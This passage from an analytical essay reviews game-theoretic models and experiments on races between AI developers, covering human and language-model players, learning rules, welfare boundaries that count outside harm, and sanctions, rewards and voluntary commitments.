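Cooperation fell from about half to around 30 per cent whether neighbours' earnings were visible or hidden, with no significant difference between the two treatments. But a neighbour's ten-point lead raised the odds that a player would change strategy by about 90 per cent when earnings were visible, compared with only about 30 per cent when they were hidden. This difference appeared mainly when the payoff gap was large. Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that people respond to the success of others, although they accept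 that an emotional reaction to earning less could produce the same pattern as deliberate copying.

In an earlier market experiment, people copied their competitors more than they copied people in the same role in other markets. This matters for a small AI industry because a developer that drops its precautions reduces its competitors' earnings, which makes it look successful to them. It doesn't reduce the earnings of companies in unrelated races, so a developer that learned from those companies instead would not mistake its rivals' losses for a reason to cut corners.

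### The AI race experiment

The experiments above use games about cooperation or output, but Fernández Domingos and Han tested behaviour in a game built from the AI race model itself. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's company. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

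The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or shared them if the race was tied. Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had played unsafe, multiplied by the treatment's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The table gives the expected earnings from a whole race for players who never change their choice, and the share of unsafe choices that the 338 participants made from the second round onward.

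| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe, each earns | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both unsafe, each earns | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe choices observed | 64% | 56% | 56% |

If players must be always safe or always unsafe, this is a coordination game at both 60 and 90 per cent. Unsafe play is risk-dominant at 60 per cent, by 75.8 to 64.4, and safe play is risk-dominant at 90 per cent, by 64.4 to 19.0. Both imitation in a large population and noisy best response would therefore predict much less unsafe play at 90 per cent than at 60, but participants behaved practically the same in both treatments.

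Fernández Domingos and Han had registered this comparison in advance, and they found no significant difference. They had also expected people who took more risk in a separate gambling task to play unsafe more often, but this did not happen. They added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing that behaviour differed from their predictions. Unsafe play was significantly more common in that treatment than in the other two, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent treatment and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment, although nationality did not significantly predict unsafe choices.

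The exploratory findings about rivals' moves and race position are less secure than they first appear. In the exploratory analysis, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. In the preregistered analysis, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, the increase was about a third and just missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

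The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. When a player had just played unsafe, being ahead was linked to slightly more unsafe play. Together, the predictors explain little of the variation in individual choices.

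To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, conditionally safe, and starting unsafe then copying the rival's last move. The fourth strategy makes unconditional safety unstable at all three risk levels because, against an always safe player, it can take one unsafe step, stay safe afterwards and win by half a step with very little risk of a setback. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, conditional safety is the only equilibrium, partly because a player who stays half a step behind an unsafe rival avoids the setback risk.

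The model matches the participants' behaviour most closely with a selection strength of 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.05. That mutation rate is about five hundred times the rate at which the rare-mutation approximation works well when payoffs have little influence. Fernández Domingos and Han fixed it at a high value to represent noise and mistakes, so it is a less firm estimate than it may appear. The selection strength is greater than it may sound. Since 50 units were worth £1, 0.01 per unit amounts to 0.5 per pound, which is lower than the 1.2 per euro in the students' prisoner's dilemma but of a similar order.

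A close fit to the average share of unsafe choices is only weak evidence for imitation. If all four strategies were equally common and payoffs had no influence, about half of all choices in a nine-round race would be unsafe. The observed shares are 56 to 64 per cent, so only a small difference remains to be explained by selection.

The experiment also tests different behaviour from that in the 2020 model. Each participant played one race and saw only the rival's choices and earnings, so nobody could copy a more successful company from another race. The results show how people respond to a rival during a race, which supports including conditional strategies in the models. They do not measure how companies copy one another between races, or how often a company tries a new approach.

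### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to large language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). At its reference setting, where selection is much stronger than in the fit to human players, the evolutionary model predicts that unsafe play falls from 99.2 per cent at a maximum risk of 10 per cent to 98.0 per cent at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 1.9 per cent at a maximum risk of 90 per cent.

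They compared this benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. When they described the game as a technology race, the model never played unsafe at any of the three risk levels. When they presented the same rules with a different story, it played unsafe up to about a third of the time.

Pham and colleagues do not treat this as a failed test of the theory, because the benchmark describes a population that evolves through copying and mutation, while the language model answered prompts. The model also had trouble following the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Its choices are therefore weak evidence of what a player who understood the game would do.

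They also compared the human participants with seven more capable models. Over the first five rounds, humans played unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for three Google Gemini models. Each model usually behaved much more uniformly than the humans did. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 per cent, but its choices hardly depended on what its rival had just done.

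Claude Opus 5 responded more sharply to risk. It played unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest. Since its overall rate of unsafe play was about a third, it must also have played mostly safe at 60 per cent risk, where the evolutionary benchmark predicts mostly unsafe play. At each risk level, its usual choice was the one that gives two identical players the highest payoff. This may be a coincidence, but copies of one model playing each other have good reason to behave differently from a population of rivals.

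The language models were also very sensitive to instructions. Seven of them were given six descriptions of their attitude to risk, and they played unsafely 50 to 98 percentage points more often under the most daring description than under the most cautious. Human participants' attitudes to risk, by contrast, were almost unrelated to their choices. Because a sentence in the prompt can outweigh the payoffs, language models are a poor substitute for data on how companies learn.

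### Three learning rules in one model

*Trust or Check?* is one of the few papers to compare several learning rules in a single model of AI governance. Developers choose whether to make safe products, and each user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product and some never do. Others check the developer's behaviour, which lowers their payoff, and stop using products they find to be unsafe. There are three types of these users. The first checks every round, the second checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row, and the third checks less often after three unsafe rounds.

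The paper runs this model with imitation under rare mutation, with replicator dynamics and with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which each player learns from its own experience. A Q-learner keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each strategy pays. After earning $r$ from a strategy, it updates that estimate by

$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha(r-Q),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. It then uses the strategy with the highest estimate, except for a small share of occasions when it picks one at random. Like a best responder, a Q-learner cares about its own payoff and ignores what rivals earn, but it doesn't need to know the payoffs in advance.

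Under both imitation and replicator dynamics, safe products become widespread when the penalty for unsafe ones exceeds the cost of safety, which is 0.5 in the examples. Users then have little need to check. The Q-learning runs all use a penalty of 0.1, so they do not test this result. Under all three methods, a penalty that low means users' checks have to keep developers building safe products, and this becomes harder as checking becomes more expensive.

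How high the cost of checking can be depends on how developers learn. Under imitation with rare mutation, strategies that relax their checks after a run of safe or unsafe rounds are common only when a check costs less than about 0.2. Under replicator dynamics, developers swing between safe and unsafe products at a cost of 0.5, and safety collapses at a cost of 1. With Q-learning, most developers are still safe at a cost of 1, and safety disappears only at around 2.

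With a penalty of 0.1 and every user adopting at first, developers do better by being unsafe only if more than about 89 per cent of users never check. Roughly one user in nine checking is therefore enough to deter unsafe development. But each of those users could avoid the effort of checking by trusting blindly, so safety declines unless something keeps them checking.

Random exploration can supply part of the minority of checking users needed to keep developers safe. If Q-learners pick a random strategy 10 per cent of the time, about 6 per cent of users check by chance alone, just over half of the minority needed. In the simulations with this exploration rate, 56 per cent of developers were still safe when a check cost 2. With faster learning and an exploration rate of 1 per cent, all developers were unsafe once a check cost 1.5. When exploration fell to 0.1 per cent, all were unsafe once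 a check cost 1.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation, because the imitation runs allow almost no experimentation (mutation) while the Q-learning runs allow a good deal. Running imitation with frequent experimentation would separate the effect of imitation from the effect of rare experimentation. The Q-learning results suggest that rare experimentation accounts for at least part of the difference, so a regulator who relied on the version with rare experimentation could conclude too early that users' checks had become too expensive to work.

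## Whose welfare the model counts

How developers learn determines which behaviour spreads, but not whether that behaviour is good for anyone. The 2020 model has a separate criterion for that. In a fast race, safety counts as better for all when the setback probability is above $1-1/s$, and below that threshold the model implies that unsafe developers should be left alone. The threshold depends on whose gains and losses are included, and it falls a lot when people outside the race are counted too.

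### A boundary that involves no dynamics

Han and colleagues find the lower boundary by comparing developers' average payoffs in an industry where all are safe and one where all are unsafe. Nobody in either industry changes strategy, so the comparison doesn't depend on mutation rate, selection strength, population size or network. Rare mutation, uneven networks and imitation affect the upper boundary, where safety starts to spread. Tests of the dynamics therefore can't confirm or refute the lower boundary. For example, if an experiment proved that companies never copy one another, it would still be 0.33 at a speed advantage of 1.5.

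Dynamics affect how much of the available payoff developers get. At a setback probability of 0.6, a safe and an unsafe developer racing each other get an average of 31.1 each, hardly more than the 30.6 that two unsafe developers get. The average payoff across an industry is therefore about 47 when 90 per cent of developers are safe, compared with 51 when all of them are.

Changing the definition of welfare can move the lower boundary. Developers' average payoff leaves out users and bystanders, and in the basic model a setback lowers only the unsafe developer's payoff.

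The definition also counts payoffs per round, not per race. Over a whole race, two safe developers each earn 51 a round for 100 rounds, or 5,100. Two unsafe developers each earn 76.5 a round for about 67 rounds, which is also 5,100 before any setback. Measured per race, safety is therefore better for developers at any positive risk, and the innovation zone disappears.

The zone exists because the model rewards finishing early as if the developer could immediately start another equally valuable race. That may be reasonable for a company that makes one product after another, but it poorly describes a race for a prize that can be won only once. If a round takes a month and developers discount later income at 5 per cent a year, finishing 33 months sooner raises the value of the prize by about 15 per cent, and the boundary falls from 0.33 to 0.13.

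### When rivals share the setback

In an extension of the model, a setback also costs a safe rival a fraction $\gamma$ of its payoff. If $\pi_{SU}$ is what a safe developer earns against an unsafe one, it now earns

$$(1-\gamma p_r)\,\pi_{SU}.$$

In the fast race this is a fraction of 1.8, so even full sharing ($\gamma=1$) moves the upper boundary only from 0.768 to 0.774. In a related result, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when players look ahead, a catastrophe common to all of them cancels out of their decision about when to deploy.

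Sharing setbacks between rivals has more effect in a slow race. If unsafe development is never detected, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones as long as the probability of a setback is below 0.5. If each developer bears only its own setbacks, conditionally safe developers spread once that probability exceeds 0.25, so between 0.25 and 0.5 the industry adopts safety even though it would earn more without it. If rivals share setbacks fully, conditionally safe developers spread only above 0.5, and this mismatch disappears. Han and colleagues conclude that shared risk improves welfare in slow races and leaves less for a regulator to do.

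This conclusion is odd, since the only change is that disasters now hurt more developers. Safe developers do worse against unsafe rivals, so fewer others copy them. The welfare comparison omits these losses because it compares two uniform industries, and in neither does a safe developer face an unsafe rival. The change also happens to make up for the setback risk that the model leaves out of conditionally safe developers' payoff, since in a slow race full sharing gives them the same payoff as including that risk would.

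The gap closes only if monitoring is also weak. At a detection probability of 0.5, always-safe developers spread at every level of risk, whether or not rivals share the setback.

The lower boundary does not move in this extension, partly because Han and colleagues do not change the payoffs between two unsafe developers. If each could also be ruined by the other's setback, and the two setbacks were independent, safety would be better in a fast race whenever the probability of a setback exceeded $1-1/\sqrt{s}$, which is 0.18 for a speed advantage $s$ of 1.5.

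### Harm to people outside the race

Han and colleagues accept that a disaster might affect society as a whole, but their extension covers only rivals in the same race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people whose likeness appears in intimate images made without their consent. Companies have less reason to prevent such harm, especially if it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

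A short calculation adds this harm to the fast race. Suppose that each unsafe developer's setback costs outsiders $d$ times what a safe developer earns, with both amounts measured per round. In units of a safe developer's payoff, an unsafe developer then contributes $(1-p_r)s$ to welfare and takes away $p_r d$ on average. Safety is better when

$$1>(1-p_r)s-p_r d,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p_r>\frac{s-1}{s+d}.$$

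With $d=0$ this is the original boundary.

| Outside harm $d$ | Safety is better above, $s=1.5$ | Safety is better above, $s=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

The upper boundary does not move, because losses that fall on other people do not affect developers' choices. At $s=1.5$ and $d=10$, the dilemma zone therefore runs from 0.04 to 0.78 and covers most of what was the innovation zone. At $s=5$, the technology with a 75 per cent chance of ruining its developer leaves the innovation zone once $d$ exceeds a third.

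*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies the same structure to a single firm deciding how much AI to deploy. If a security breach costs the firm $L$ with probability $p$, and outsiders lose $e$ times as much, the expected damage to society is $(1+e)pL$. The firm considers only $pL$, so it may deploy more AI than is best for society, but never less.

The same correction applies to the advice to encourage risk-taking in slow races. At a detection probability of 0.5 and a setback probability of 0.2, two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each. Subtracting outside harm leaves the unsafe developers' total at $1.2-0.2d$ each, so their advantage is gone at $d=1$. At $d=10$ the total is negative, so society would be better off without the technology than with an unsafe version.

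With no detection, two unsafe developers would earn 1.6 each, and the advice would hold for $d$ up to 3. But if detection also protects outsiders from harm, cutting it would raise $d$.

Nobody has measured $d$, and it must vary widely. For marketing software it may be close to zero, in which case the original advice still holds. A system that runs part of a power grid could do damage worth many times its developer's income. The race experiment with human players doesn't help estimate $d$ because only the players themselves could lose from a setback, which Fernández Domingos and Han list among its limitations.

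### Sanctions and rewards

Outside harm also affects the group's warnings about over-regulation, which come mainly from two papers on how to make developers safer. In Han and colleagues' study of incentives, safe developers can punish unsafe rivals or reward safe ones. Punishers and rewarders always act safely themselves. After a rival makes an unsafe move, a punisher cuts the rival's speed by $s_\beta$ and its own by $s_\alpha$, for example by reporting the misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. A rewarder gives up $s_\alpha$ of its own speed to raise a safe rival's speed by $s_\beta$, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff.

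Punishment can work even when it hurts both sides equally. If both lose at least $s$, neither makes any further progress, and nobody wins the prize. Punishers are then risk-dominant over unsafe developers above $1-1/s$, which covers the whole dilemma zone. If both lose less than $s$, the race lasts $r=(W-s_\alpha)/(s-s_\alpha)$ rounds and the condition is

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s+2W/r}.$$

(The paper prints $2Wr$, but its derivation gives $2W/r$.) With $s=1.5$ and a loss of 1 on each side, the race lasts 198 rounds instead of 67, and the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.60.

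Punishment can slow an unsafe rival so much more than the punisher that the punisher wins the race. For example, a punisher that gives up 0.3 in speed to take 1 from its rival moves at 0.7 while the rival moves at 0.5. Safety then spreads even where setbacks are rare, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation because it lowers developers' average payoff in the innovation zone.

Rewards avoid this problem in the model. A rewarder is risk-dominant over an unsafe developer when

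$$p_r>1-\frac{1+s_\beta-s_\alpha}{3s},$$

so a reward helps only if it adds more speed than it costs. Giving up 1.5 to add 3 lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44. But a safe developer that accepts rewards and gives none always does better than a rewarder, so rewarders stay rare. Their role is to displace unsafe developers and then give way to ordinary safe ones, whom unsafe developers can invade again. At low risk this cycle leaves unsafe development dominant, which Han and colleagues count as a success.

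They advise rewards when the risk of a technology is unknown and strong sanctions when it is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products. Counting outsiders' welfare weakens the case for rewards when the risk is unknown. At a setback probability of 0.1, universal safety is over-regulation only if $d$ is below 3.5. Above that, sanctions produce the better outcome and rewards leave the harmful one in place. A regulator who does not know the risk probably does not know $d$ either.

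### Voluntary commitments

To avoid punishing useful risk-taking, Han and colleagues later let two developers agree, before the race starts, to take precautions. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and making it may slightly reduce each developer's payoff in every round. A developer who refuses can skip precautions without penalty. If a developer accepts and then breaks the agreement, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down.

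The version with punishment by rivals has five strategies:

- accept, be safe if the rival also accepts and unsafe otherwise, but never punish;
- behave the same way, but punish a rival who breaks the agreement;
- accept and then be unsafe;
- refuse and be unsafe;
- refuse and be safe anyway.

Developers who openly refuse the agreement and skip precautions prevail at low risk, punishers at intermediate risk, and developers who are safe without an agreement at high risk. Some cheaters survive when punishing slows the punisher as much as the punished developer. Results are similar when an institution punishes instead of rivals. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the race without incentives, with unconditional sanctions and with commitments. Both interventions reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone, but only sanctions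 also reduce it in the innovation zone.

The payoffs explain why commitments fit the zones so well. When a punisher meets a developer who refuses to commit, it skips precautions too, so both earn the same amount, which is 30.6 at a setback probability of 0.6. Two punishers keep their agreement and earn 51 each, less the cost of making it. Punishers therefore have an advantage over refusers when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, the same comparison that sets the lower boundary.

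Two developers who can make a binding agreement choose what is best for the two of them, and outsiders are not party to it. With a setback probability of 0.2 and $d=10$, each developer gains 10.2 a round if both refuse to commit, while outsiders lose 102 for each developer. By design, commitments do not change this outcome.

Whether real pledges bind developers is a separate problem. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. Han and colleagues believe that ordinary legal contracts could enforce safety agreements and would need fewer new legal mechanisms than the Windfall Clause.

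### Benefits that society forgoes

The modellers can reasonably reply that missing out on a benefit is also a loss. Han and colleagues find that welfare is highest where risk is low and the speed advantage is large, and warn that misplaced regulation there would "destroy this significant social welfare gained through innovation". In the overview, Han adds that heavy rules burden small start-ups most and may leave the market to a few large companies.

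The reply has more force if outsiders also gain from the technology. Suppose that whenever developers succeed, users gain $g$ times as much as the developers do, and that they too benefit from getting the technology sooner. The fast-race boundary then becomes

$$p_r>\frac{s-1}{s+d/(1+g)}.$$

At a speed advantage of 1.5, outside harm of $d=10$ lowers the boundary to 0.04 if users gain nothing, but only to 0.20 if they gain nine times as much as developers. Counting outsiders' welfare therefore favours strict rules when a disaster would harm outsiders much more than success would benefit them, but not always.

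Counting harm to consumers can even reduce the best level of spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), harm grows with the amount that firms produce. Spending more on safety makes each product less harmful, but it also leads firms to produce more, which increases the number of products that can cause accidents. Which effect is larger depends on the costs related to safety. The race model lacks this trade-off because its number of products is fixed.

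Regulation also has costs. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, studied a prisoner's dilemma and defined welfare as the population's total payoff minus what an institution spends on incentives. Rewards and punishments of the same strength and cost produced the same level of cooperation, but rewards gave positive welfare in many more cases. Welfare was often highest when only part of the population cooperated. It peaked at about half the population cooperating when each unit spent on rewards added only 0.7 to a cooperator's payoff, and at about 80 per cent when each unit spent on punishment took 3 from a defector.

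Rewards have an advantage over fines partly because of how this model counts welfare. A reward stays in the population as income, while a fine is lost. Punishment would look better if a government collected the fines and spent them usefully.

Han and colleagues argue that the same measure should guide work on technology safety. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) says that models of outside intervention still largely overlook welfare. Han and colleagues' measure is wider than the 2020 model's because it includes the institution's spending, but it still leaves out everyone except the players and the institution.

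### Safety as a public good

A model can also assume that safety protects everybody or nobody. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) asked when AI researchers and organisations will follow ethics guidelines that nobody enforces. Their population of 100 meets in groups of $N$. Each member starts with an endowment of 1 and can spend a fraction $c$ of it on following the guidelines. If too few members of a group do so, everyone in the group loses a fraction $m$ of the endowment with probability $r$, including those who followed the guidelines.

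If everybody follows the guidelines, each member keeps $1-c$. If nobody does, each keeps $1-rm$ on average, so the group is better off following them whenever $rm$ is larger than $c$. This condition, like the one in the race model, doesn't depend on the dynamics. But an individual gains from complying only if it brings the group up to the threshold. If half the members of a group must comply and half the population does, one person's choice decides the outcome with probability 0.38 in a group of five and 0.18 in a group of twenty. Compliance therefore benefits an individual only if $rm$ is at least $2.7c$ in the group of five and $5.7c$ in the group of twenty.

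LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend small groups, requirements that are easy to meet, and an accurate understanding of the risks. They also warn against combining many demands in one document, because people who would accept each demand separately may reject the document. Their simulations use a mutation rate of 0.1, so these results do not depend on the rare-mutation approximation.

LaCroix and Mohseni, like Han and colleagues, favour voluntary agreements, but for a different reason. In the commitments model, voluntary participation protects developers who want to take risks. LaCroix and Mohseni value it because it lets people willing to cooperate find one another, do well together and set an example for others.

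LaCroix and Mohseni disagree with the race modellers about which mistake is worse. They argue that failing to cooperate when it matters does more harm than cooperating needlessly, so overstating the dangers may do less harm than understating them. This is nearly the opposite of the warning about over-regulation, and the difference comes from what each model includes. In the public-good model, skipping precautions does not bring a useful technology any sooner, so the loss from needless caution can never exceed $c$. In the fast race with a setback probability of 0.1, needless caution reduces each developer's payoff by 17.9 a round, or about a quarter.

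Even the public-good model limits the damage to the group that took the risk. A member can lose at most its own endowment, and a failure in one laboratory causes no loss to members of other groups. Adding losses for outsiders would make compliance worthwhile for society at a lower level of risk, but it would give members no further reason to comply.
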